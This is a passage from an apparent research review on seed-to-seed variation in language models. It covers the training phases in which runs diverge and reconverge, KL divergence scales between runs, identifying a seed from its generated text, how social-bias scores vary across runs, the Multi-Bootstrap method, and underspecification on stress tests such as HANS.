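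The fourth phase begins at about the time induction heads form. Induction heads are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues tracked the heads' formation indirectly, by measuring how much better a run predicted the 500th token of a text when it saw the preceding 400 tokens instead of 50. They suggest that induction heads may also stabilize training.

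The only evidence for this is that the timing coincides, and the learning rate changes at nearly the same point. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps and then declines. Smaller updates could also let the runs stabilize. But the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that convergence differed among the three smallest PolyPythias sizes, which share the same learning rates.

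### How runs can improve and still grow apart

The loss on the test text fell almost continuously throughout training, even while the runs became less similar to each other. Runs can therefore get better at predicting the text without becoming more similar.

Suppose that "she spread her toast with" is followed by "butter" half the time and by "jam" the other half. To keep the example small, suppose that the runs choose between only four words:

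| Stage | Run P: butter, jam, water, time | Run Q: butter, jam, water, time | Average loss of each run (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context ignored | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Context partly learned | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Context mostly learned | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |

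Both runs improve at every stage. In the middle stage, both have learned that "water" and "time" are unlikely, but one assigns too much probability to "butter" and the other to "jam". Runs that matched the true probabilities exactly would also match each other, but runs that don't can be equally good while making different errors.

### Do other models and measures show the same phases?

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their five GPT-2 runs. They calculated each run's surprisal on a million tokens of unseen text and correlated the results between runs. The correlation peaked when the runs were predicting from word frequencies, dipped as their predictions came to resemble five-word statistics, and then rose for the rest of training. The peak came at around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens, whereas the PolyPythias runs were closest after about 500 million. The phases therefore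 occurred in the same order under both training recipes, but at different points in training.

The correlation between any two of these GPT-2 runs stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000. Correlation is a lenient measure, so this does not imply much closer agreement than a kappa of 0.5. Some tokens are easy for any model and others are hard, so even models that differ in many details will have highly correlated surprisals. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onward, both between seeds and between a transformer and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV.

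Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence partly for this reason. Two models that predict only from word frequencies, one more confidently than the other, would have almost perfectly correlated surprisals but different probabilities. Conversely, two untrained networks have nearly uncorrelated surprisals, even when both assign probabilities very close to uniform.

They also looked for the phases on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, comparing how each run divided its probability between the correct and incorrect sentence of a pair, and found broadly the same pattern. In the MultiBERTs, they found divergence followed by slow reconvergence. They could not confirm the two earlier phases there because that suite has no public checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000.

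Agreement in answers and agreement in probabilities don't change at exactly the same times. Kappa on the science tests peaked around step 1,000, but the KL divergence had been rising since about step 256. One possible reason is that probabilities can drift apart for some time before many answers change. For the same reason, probabilities can move slightly closer together without raising kappa. Kappa stayed near 0.5 after step 10,000, while the larger models' probabilities were moving closer together.

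### Where the runs agree

Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions in the text by the actual next token to find out where the runs agree. Before step 256, the type of token made little difference to how much they agreed, since the runs were hardly using context. After that, the runs stayed relatively close where the next token was common and moved far apart where it was rare. On rare tokens, the finished runs were further apart than the untrained networks had been.

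Training still improved the predictions, since the loss fell on every category of token examined. Untrained networks make similar predictions because none of them gives any token a high probability. Two trained runs may give high probabilities to different rare surnames, and both may still predict better than an untrained network.

Runs also agreed more where the next word was a function word, such as "the", "she", "of" or "must", than where it was a noun, verb or adjective. In the 410-million-parameter models, the distances between runs for all three types of noun in the analysis were similar to or larger at the end of training than at initialization. Runs agreed more on verbs than on nouns, especially on simple forms such as the past tense. They agreed less on participles than on these simple forms.

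Function words are also common, so frequency may explain much of their advantage. Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, and it supported their main results. However, Chang and colleagues found that function words tended to vary more between runs after accounting for frequency and several other properties, although the effects differed by type. Chang and colleagues compared the whole course of a token's surprisal during training, while Fehlauer and colleagues compared complete sets of probabilities at one step. It remains unclear whether function words have an advantage beyond their frequency.

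Frequency mattered in both studies. In the GPT-2 runs, token frequency explained about 20% of the differences in how much tokens varied between runs. All the text properties together explained only 28%, so most of the differences had other causes. Variation between runs was also slightly higher in longer contexts.

The PolyPythias runs agreed closely only on very predictable tokens, those to which the finished models gave a very low surprisal. They diverged about as much on tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit (a probability of 50%) as on tokens with more than 8 bits (a probability below 0.4%). The examples with the lowest divergence include "ied" and "ptions", the ends of words whose beginnings leave few alternatives. Those with the highest include "LEY" and "äll", fragments of unusual or capitalized words.

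### Larger models come back together

Model size had its clearest effect in the fourth phase, when runs of larger models moved back toward each other faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities.

Limited capacity is a natural explanation. A small network cannot represent every regularity in the text, and different seeds may lead it to keep different ones. Long training may also contribute. Models of every size were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model but only 730 for the 410-million-parameter model. Van der Wal and colleagues saw test scores fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, and most sharply in the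 smallest models. They link this decline to a known weakness of small models, whose internal representations have too few dimensions to predict a large vocabulary well. This could have kept small runs from becoming more alike late in training, but it doesn't explain why they failed to reconverge between steps 2,000 and 10,000.

The study by Fehlauer and colleagues probably understates how close healthy runs get at 410 million parameters, because four of its ten pairs at that size include seed 3, one of the two outlier runs. Kishino and colleagues found that the final models from seeds 3 and 4 were significantly further from the other seeds than the others were from each other, and they excluded both from their main analysis. Removing seed 3 from the Fehlauer study should make its largest models look more alike and strengthen the size trend.

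The small text sample is a more general weakness. Neighboring tokens come from the same passages, so the 4,662 tokens provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would, particularly about rare words. All the text comes from one mostly English corpus. The size result covers models from 14 to 410 million parameters, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

### How far apart are two seeds?

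A KL divergence is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Kishino and colleagues provide a scale by applying one method to many kinds of model pairs. They compute the log-probability each model assigns to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, which average 972 bytes. For any two models, they take the difference between the log-probabilities on each passage and subtract the average difference. Half the mean square of the results is an estimate of the KL divergence, which they divide by the length of the passages to get bits per byte. For the Pythia models, they first remove 300 passages with erratic scores.

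| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after reducing its weights to 8-bit precision | 0.44 |
| Pythia models of different sizes, 410M to 6.9B | 0.48 |
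| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Two healthy seeds are thus much closer to each other than two models picked at random. They are also closer than the 410M model is to the next larger Pythia model in the comparison, which has 1 billion parameters and is 0.28 bits per byte away. The gap of 0.12 bits per byte between seeds is still not negligible. At about 4.7 bytes per token, it is roughly 0.39 nats per token, nearly as much as the 0.44 nats between the two runs that disagreed about butter and jam. In real text, however, this is an average over many tokens where the runs barely differ and some where they differ a great deal.

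The seven runs were also about equally far from one another, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 bits per byte in the distances between them. They did not fall into two or three groups of similar models.

The gap is too large to come from stopping each run at an arbitrary step. Around step 100,000, the original 410M run's predictions changed by only 0.023 bits per byte in 1,000 steps, and these changes hardly accumulated. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, their KL divergence from the starting point grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.15, so ten times as many steps increased it by a factor of only about 1.4. The run's weights kept drifting, but its predictions stayed in a small region. If other seeds behave the same way, each run's predictions settle in a different region.

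The comparisons with fine-tuning and 8-bit precision are less reliable because they come from other collections of models, many of them much larger than 410 million parameters, and because the estimate depends on an approximation that works best for similar models. By this estimate, rounding the weights to 8 bits changes a model almost four times as much as pretraining it again from another seed, which is surprising because developers routinely use such rounding with little loss of quality. The figures for Pythia checkpoints, seeds and sizes make a fairer comparison.

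### Can text reveal the seed that produced it?

If two runs assign different probabilities, the text they generate should differ too. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could detect such differences. They trained three models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the data order. The models had similar test scores, such as 52.2%, 51.4% and 52.0% on HellaSwag.

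Each model then received the first 50 characters of each of a million web pages and continued the text for up to 512 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues trained two classifiers to identify which model had written a text. One used only how often each token appeared, while the other, a pretrained transformer, could also use word order and meaning. The researchers ran the same test on models that differed in other ways.

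| Models to tell apart | Chance (%) | Word counts (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six 7B models from different families | 16.7 | 49.2 | 85.0 |
| Three sizes (0.5B, 1B and 3B), same data | 33.3 | 39.0 | 55.6 |
| Three learning rates, 1B | 33.3 | 39.4 | 49.4 |
| Three seeds, 1B | 33.3 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Three sets of initial weights, same data order, 1B | 33.3 | 38.0 | 39.9 |

The transformer classifier identified the right seed for 46.1% of the texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The seed therefore has a detectable effect on the text, but one text is usually not enough to identify the seed. When the candidates were different model families instead of seeds, the same kind of classifier was right 85.0% of the time, even with six candidates.

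The transformer did only slightly better than word counts at telling seeds apart, so it was probably detecting mostly differences in how often the models used certain words. Data order seems to be the main source of these differences. Word counts worked about as well when only the data order changed as when both the data order and the initial weights changed, but they worked less well when only the initial weights changed. This may be because text from late in training has a stronger influence on a model's word choice.

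A larger sample of texts would make it much easier to identify the model. Suppose the classifier is right on 46% of texts from each model and splits its errors evenly between the other two. If it classified 100 independent texts from the same model, the right model would be its most frequent answer about 98% of the time.

Someone with access to the models' weights could do better still, by calculating the probability each model assigns to the text. The KL divergence is the average evidence per token from this test. The estimate for two 410M seeds is 0.39 nats per token, so 100 tokens would provide about 39 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the right model. The 1B seeds may well be closer together, but even a tenth of that divergence would typically give odds of about 50 to 1 after 100 tokens. The classifiers' modest accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the models were almost identical.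 Much of the difference lies in the exact probabilities of particular words in particular contexts, which are hard for a classifier to learn from text alone.

The trace became fainter with more training. Suzuki and colleagues trained more 1B models and tested the transformer classifier at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion training tokens. Its accuracy fell both for models that differed only in data order and for those that differed only in initial weights. This fits the slow reconvergence in the larger PolyPythias models and extends it to models more than twice as large, although a classifier's accuracy is only an indirect measure of the distance between models.

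Differences between models were still detectable after fine-tuning. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three 1B models with different pretrained weights on the same instructions in the same order, the transformer still identified the source of 40.8% of the texts. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) likewise found detectable differences between models fine-tuned from a single base model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

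## Do the runs pick up the same social biases?

Runs of the same recipe learn similar stereotypes on average, but two of them can score very differently on a bias test. In the clearest case, Sellam and colleagues tested all 25 MultiBERTs runs for gender bias and found that the bias varied far more between seeds than accuracy did on the same test.

### Gender bias in 25 runs of BERT

The test was Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences about 60 occupations. Each sentence contains a pronoun, and the system has to identify the person the pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", the context shows that "she" is the mechanic. A system that associates mechanics with men may pick the customer, yet get the same sentence right when the pronoun is "he".

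BERT doesn't directly output whether a pronoun and a noun refer to the same person, so Sellam and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict this from its internal representations. They kept BERT's weights fixed. For each run, they trained five classifiers that differed only in their random seeds.

The bias score is based on how much more readily the classifier links each of 60 occupations to "she" than to "he". It is the correlation between these gaps and official US figures on the share of women in each occupation. A score of 0 means that the gaps have no linear relationship with the employment figures, and 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship. The score doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so a classifier with tiny gaps could still score 1.

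Accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2% across the seeds, while the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one run could have concluded that BERT's outputs barely reflect occupational stereotypes, or that they reflect them strongly.

### Is the pretraining seed responsible?

The classifiers also add randomness, so Sellam and colleagues checked how much of the variation came from pretraining. They averaged the bias scores of each run's five classifiers. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. They then drew random groups of five classifiers from the whole collection, regardless of run. The averages of these groups had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

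If the pretraining seed did not matter, five classifiers from the same run would be no more alike than any other five, and the two standard deviations would match. If all the classifiers for a run had identical scores, the first standard deviation would be √5, or about 2.24, times the second. The actual ratio is about 2.2. Even allowing for rounding, this implies that the pretraining seed accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance in bias scores.

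Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 classifiers for each of five runs, seeds 0 to 4. Seeds 0, 2, 3 and 4 looked more alike than before, so some of their earlier differences had come from the classifiers. Seed 1 still stood out, with a bias correlation of 0.571 against 0.368 for seed 0 (a difference of 0.203, p = 0.009). The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because they tested this pair after noticing that seed 1 was unusual, and five seeds form ten possible pairs. The comparison across all 25 runs is stronger evidence.

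### How the Multi-Bootstrap works

The p-value comes from the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the seeds and the test items. The items here are the 60 occupations, treated as a sample of all the occupations the test could have included.

Suppose that a treatment is meant to reduce bias, and that researchers measure three runs on three test items before and after it:

| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
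|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Item 2 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| Item 3 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.7 → 0.4 |

Overall, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.3. To find out how much this result depends on the particular seeds and items, the method simulates repeats of the experiment:

1. Draw three seeds at random with replacement, for example C, A and C.
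2. Draw three items in the same way, for example 1, 1 and 3.
3. Average the scores of the drawn seeds on the drawn items. Here the average is 0.73 before the treatment and 0.46 after it, a drop of 0.28.
4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 draws) and record how much the drop varies.

The p-value is the share of draws in which the effect goes the other way. The method draws whole rows and columns, never single cells, because all the scores in a column come from the same run and may all be too high if that run is unusually biased.

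This is the paired form of the method, which applies when each treated model is a modified copy of an untreated run. It uses the same draw of seeds for both groups. If the researchers had pretrained the treated models separately, treated seed A would have no connection to untreated seed A. In that case, the unpaired form applies, which draws seeds separately for each group but still uses the same items for both.

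An unpaired draw can make the treatment seem to increase bias. For example, it might pick seed B three times for the untreated group, with an average of 0.3, and seed C three times for the treated group, with an average of 0.4. If all three items are kept, such reversals occur in 13 of the 729 possible draws, for a p-value of 0.018. They never occur with pairing, because bias fell in every run.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for scores that are averages over test items, such as accuracy, given enough seeds and items. The proof does not cover the Winogender bias score, which is a correlation. The researchers conjecture that the method also works for many other scores.

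### Testing a remedy

Sellam and colleagues used the method to evaluate counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps "he" and "she" in the training text to weaken the link between gender and occupation. They trained each of the 25 runs for another 50,000 steps on the altered text. In the paired analysis, the bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy hardly changed. Bias fell in most runs but not all.

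Comparing single runs could easily have missed this effect. The standard deviation across runs is 0.11, so the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of about 0.16, as large as the effect. If treated runs vary as much as untreated ones, comparing one untreated run with one separately pretrained treated run would show an effect in the wrong direction about one time in seven.

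They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text to see whether this would reduce bias further. The new models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that saw such text only at the end. (The second figure differs slightly from the 0.261 above because it comes from a separate set of random draws.) Whether the difference looks convincing depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

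| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have made the improvement look well established, but when the occupations are resampled too, it could be chance. The occupations contribute more of the uncertainty than the seeds do, so adding occupations to the test would reduce it more than adding runs. The comparison is also confounded, because the models trained from scratch had 20 hidden tokens per sequence instead of 80.

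### Earlier results and individual professions

Bias scores on StereoSet already varied with the seed in a 2020 comparison of five runs of BERT-Large (340 million parameters). StereoSet gives a model stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical versions of a text, and its combined score rewards models that reject the nonsense without favoring the stereotype. The five runs differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. The runs were more alike in rejecting nonsense than in their preference for stereotypes. This is probably because pretraining directly rewards a model for recognizing sensible text, but many different sets of associations can produce almost the same loss.

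Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measured gender bias for 923 individual professions in five MultiBERTs runs. They gave each run templates such as "[blank] is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". To smooth out short-term fluctuations, they averaged each ratio over checkpoints from the second half of training.

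The resulting scores had a correlation of only about 0.60 between seeds. If each score is the sum of a shared part and a run-specific part, the shared part accounts for about 60% of the variance between professions. The runs therefore agree on many professions, but one run's scores don't reliably predict another's for a particular job.

The scores also changed within a run. Tang and Jiang tracked the ratios in a single run of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, after the loss had leveled off. The standard deviation over the remaining checkpoints ranged from 21% to 95% of the average ratio, depending on the profession. The ratios were hardly more stable for common professions than for rare ones. Some of the difference between two runs may therefore come from when training stopped, although averaging over checkpoints should have removed much of this effect from the comparison between seeds.

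### Are the tests unreliable?

Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variance between seeds on the gender-bias tests they ran on PolyPythias, but they suggest that it comes from unreliable tests, with too few items or badly written ones, rather than from real differences in bias. They did not test this explanation.

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), an earlier paper led by van der Wal, treats agreement between seeds as a form of test-retest reliability, the consistency of a test when it is repeated. On that view, a score that changes with the seed may reflect the seed more than the corpus or the type of model. This leaves open whether the runs actually differ in bias.

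Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters on StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,677 sentence pairs. In one pair, for example, the first sentence claims that old people can't learn new tricks and the second claims the same of young people. The score on each test is the share of items on which a model prefers the stereotypical sentence, after adjusting for length.

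In all ten runs, bias scores rose quickly early in training and then changed little. The final scores had a seed spread of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for some types of bias varied far more across seeds. In the table below, the "coin flips" column shows the seed spread that would result if every run chose at random between the two sentences in each item. This is the largest spread that independent noise on individual items can produce.

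| Test and type of bias | Items | Average of ten seeds (%) | Seed spread (points) | Coin flips (points) | Spread across 25 data recipes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,677 | 51.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.77 |
| Race or color | 508 | 48.8 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| Gender | 320 | 58.5 | 1.31 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| Nationality | 216 | 44.3 | 2.48 | 3.40 | 2.37 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 61.5 | 1.53 | 3.63 | 2.31 |
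| Religion | 111 | 38.0 | 1.74 | 4.75 | 2.93 |
| Age | 91 | 43.5 | 3.85 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 57.1 | 5.91 | 5.89 | 3.93 |
| Disability | 65 | 72.3 | 3.91 | 6.20 | 3.08 |
| StereoSet, all | 2,106 | 58.3 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Race | 962 | 54.0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| Profession | 810 | 60.8 | 1.16 | 1.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender | 255 | 65.0 | 1.36 | 3.13 | 1.65 |
| Religion | 79 | 64.2 | 2.74 | 5.63 | 2.70 |

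Differences between seeds should be interpreted cautiously in small categories such as physical appearance, which has only 72 pairs. Scores in this category ranged from 45.8% to 65.3% across the seeds, a difference of 14 pairs. Ten models choosing at random would typically have a range almost as large, so the scores are weak evidence that some seeds have no bias and others have strong bias.

The spread in overall CrowS-Pairs scores needs a different explanation. It is as large as it would be if every run had chosen by coin flip, but the runs weren't guessing, since all ten preferred the stereotype in at least 64% of the disability pairs. Some runs must therefore have favored stereotypes more or less than the others across many pairs at once. The two lowest scores, 50.1% and 48.8%, belong to seeds 3 and 4, the outlier runs with loss spikes.

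Without these two runs, the seed spread falls from 1.21 to 0.73 points on CrowS-Pairs and from 0.84 to 0.58 on StereoSet. The formula D = 2Nσ² from the discussion of test scores implies that two healthy runs would give opposite results on about 18% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 14% of the StereoSet items. That much disagreement is plausible, so variation on individual items is enough to explain the remaining spread.

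Healthy runs that score higher on one test don't tend to score higher on the other, as we would expect if some were more biased in general. Among the eight healthy runs, the correlation between the two scores is −0.57, which is not reliably different from zero with so few runs. Across all ten runs it is 0.47, but only because seed 4 came last on both tests. For overall scores at this size, the evidence favors van der Wal and colleagues. The differences between healthy runs are about what a limited set of test items would produce even if the runs were equally biased overall.

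The Winogender result is harder to dismiss in this way. The difference between seeds 0 and 1 remained when Sellam and colleagues resampled the occupations, which suggests that it would also appear with other occupations. But Winogender is a single kind of test, and the BERT runs are smaller and learned a different task.

Differences on individual items also matter, even when they cancel out in the average. If one run associates surgeons with men and another associates pilots with men, their overall scores may be equal, but the two runs will treat a user who asks about surgeons differently. A benchmark with too few items to show which run is more biased overall can still reveal real differences in the runs' associations.

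But such associations can be hard to tell apart from reactions to wording. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave existing models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral views. With the order of the answer options reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a consistent response to only 19% of the items on a sexism questionnaire, even though its weights had not changed. Tang and Jiang, however, repeated their test with "works as" in place of "is" and found broadly the same results, so the low agreement between seeds was not specific to one phrasing.

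Bias scores don't always depend so heavily on the seed. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) found that gender-bias scores were mostly consistent across seeds for word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. But the paper also found that three ways of calculating the scores disagreed with one another, so consistent scores across seeds don't guarantee that a test measures bias well.

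CrowS-Pairs has a problem of this second kind. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference, but in Yahia and colleagues' results, OLMo 2 1B, an open model from another family, preferred the stereotype in only 21% of the religion pairs before any training. An untrained model has not learned any stereotypes and gives all tokens about equal probability, so its preference presumably depends on how the sentences divide into tokens. The low religion scores of all ten PolyPythias runs may partly have the same cause, in which case their agreement reflects the test's design as well as a shared bias. The disability scores are more convincing evidence of shared bias, because the untrained OLMo model scored close to 50% on those pairs.

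### Does the seed matter more than the training data?

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 DataDecide models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text, or "data recipe". Scores varied more across the recipes than across the ten seeds, with standard deviations of 1.77 versus 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 versus 0.84 on StereoSet.

The comparison is rough because the two groups of models differ in size, architecture and length of training. Each data recipe also has only one run, so the spread across recipes includes seed noise. If the 1B models have the same seed spread as the ten 410M runs, the data alone would account for a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Using the smaller seed spread of the eight healthy runs raises these estimates to 1.6 and 1.0. The choice of data seems to affect the overall scores somewhat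 more than the seed does, but not by an order of magnitude.

For some types of bias, such as physical appearance and profession, the scores varied more across seeds than across data recipes. Different data should add to the seed noise, so this probably reflects chance, the two outlier runs or differences between the two groups of models. It doesn't show that data has no effect on these biases.

Seed noise also makes it hard to attribute changes in bias to particular data. A model trained on a mix of three quarters DCLM-Baseline and one quarter Dolma 1.7 scored 63.5% on StereoSet, compared with 61.9% for DCLM-Baseline alone and 61.0% for Dolma 1.7 alone. Yahia and colleagues take such results as evidence that mixing has irregular effects, but the 1.6-point gap between the mix and DCLM-Baseline could be chance, because the seed alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation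 of 0.8 to 1.2 points.

Filtering had a larger effect. Keeping only the top-rated 10% of documents in one web corpus raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points, two to four times the standard deviation expected from changing the seed. This effect is more likely to be real, although it is one of many comparisons. The same filter lowered the score by 1.85 points on another corpus.

The runs probably share so much of their bias because they share a corpus. For each test item, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the stereotypical words occurred near each other in the training text. After adjusting for word frequency and sentence length, they found that the models tended to prefer the stereotype more on items whose words were more strongly associated in the corpus. The relationship held consistently from step 2,000 onward in their tests on OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B.

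Although the seed has some effect on bias, Yahia and colleagues advise against training several runs and releasing the least biased one, because the runs closest to 50% differed between the two tests and the rankings kept changing during training. The run closest to 50% was seed 3 on CrowS-Pairs and seed 4 on StereoSet, so choosing by either score would have selected an outlier run that also did worse on ordinary tests.

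Later training may not remove the differences either. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But the two bases differed in much more than their seeds, and the study varied only the fine-tuning seeds. It is still an open question whether the smaller differences between two pretraining seeds would also survive fine-tuning.

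## Do the runs behave alike on unfamiliar inputs?

Runs agree less on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. Two runs with nearly equal test scores can apply different rules to the same unfamiliar sentence. Unfamiliar inputs are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. Most of the evidence comes from BERT models that researchers fine-tuned before testing. Fine-tuning has its own random seed, so a difference between two such models can come from either pretraining or fine-tuning.

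### Underspecification

The solutions x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy x + y = 10, but they give different values for x − y. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning often has a similar problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the seed, and the models may behave very differently on other kinds of input.

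Some failures on unfamiliar inputs have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model had to use them to get the best score, and every run should learn to rely on them. In an underspecified recipe, the training data don't favor the bad rule over the good one, so different runs may learn different rules.

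Comparing seeds can help distinguish the two cases. D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests, which probe one behavior with specially chosen or modified inputs. If all runs do equally badly on a stress test, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data. If their stress-test scores vary widely while their ordinary test scores match, the recipe is underspecified.

### A test that word overlap gets wrong

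The best-studied case is natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually fine-tune models for this task on MNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs from several genres. In MNLI, hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise tend to be entailed, so a model can score well by checking for shared words, without analyzing the grammar.

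HANS tests whether a model uses this shortcut. One of its pairs has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap wrongly answers "entailment". HANS also tests for two narrower shortcuts, which are to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or whenever it is a complete clause within the premise. For each shortcut, HANS has pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Scoring merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so guessing would get half of the pairs right.

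In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the public BERT-Base model 100 times on MNLI. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
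| MNLI, ordinary pairs | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, word-overlap counterexamples | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| – with a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| – with "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, unbroken-stretch counterexamples | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
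| HANS, clause counterexamples | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

Unfamiliar inputs can expose both faults that depend on the seed and faults that all the runs share. The models were almost indistinguishable on ordinary pairs, but when the subject and object were swapped, one model got two thirds of the pairs right and another got none. On passive sentences, none of the 100 models got more than 4% of the pairs right. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", almost every model accepted that the senators helped the managers.

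The models also shared many of their ordinary mistakes. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI sentence pairs. All 100 models were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, about a third of the mistakes a typical model made. Some of these pairs are probably mislabeled.

### Stress tests on five pretraining seeds

McCoy and colleagues used only one pretrained model, so their study cannot measure the effect of the pretraining seed. They conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining would make the results vary even more.

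D'Amour and colleagues tested this with the same five BERT-Large runs whose StereoSet scores varied so much. They fine-tuned each run 20 times on MNLI, producing 100 models. Accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4% on MNLI pairs from the same genres as the fine-tuning data, and from 83.8% to 84.7% on pairs from other genres. The researchers then tested the models on HANS and on a suite of MNLI-style pairs with modifications such as spelling errors or added meaningless phrases like "and true is true". Scores varied much more on most of these tests than on MNLI.

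To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, they calculated an F statistic for each test. It compares the variation between the averages of the five pretraining seeds with the variation among models that share a pretraining seed. An F near 1 means the pretraining seed makes no visible difference. With 20 fine-tuned models per seed, the pretraining seed accounts for an estimated (F − 1)/(F + 19) of the variance in accuracy, shown in the third column below.

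| Test | F | Share of variance from the pretraining seed | Rank correlation with MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres | 1.7 | 3% | – |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.2 | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Length mismatch | 4.8 | 16% | 0.33 |
| Added word overlap | 10.0 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.0 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Antonyms | 15.5 | 42% | 0.05 |
| Added negation | 19.6 | 48% | 0.17 |
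| Spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% | 0.40 |

(Where the suite has two versions of a test, the table shows the one based on the same genres.)

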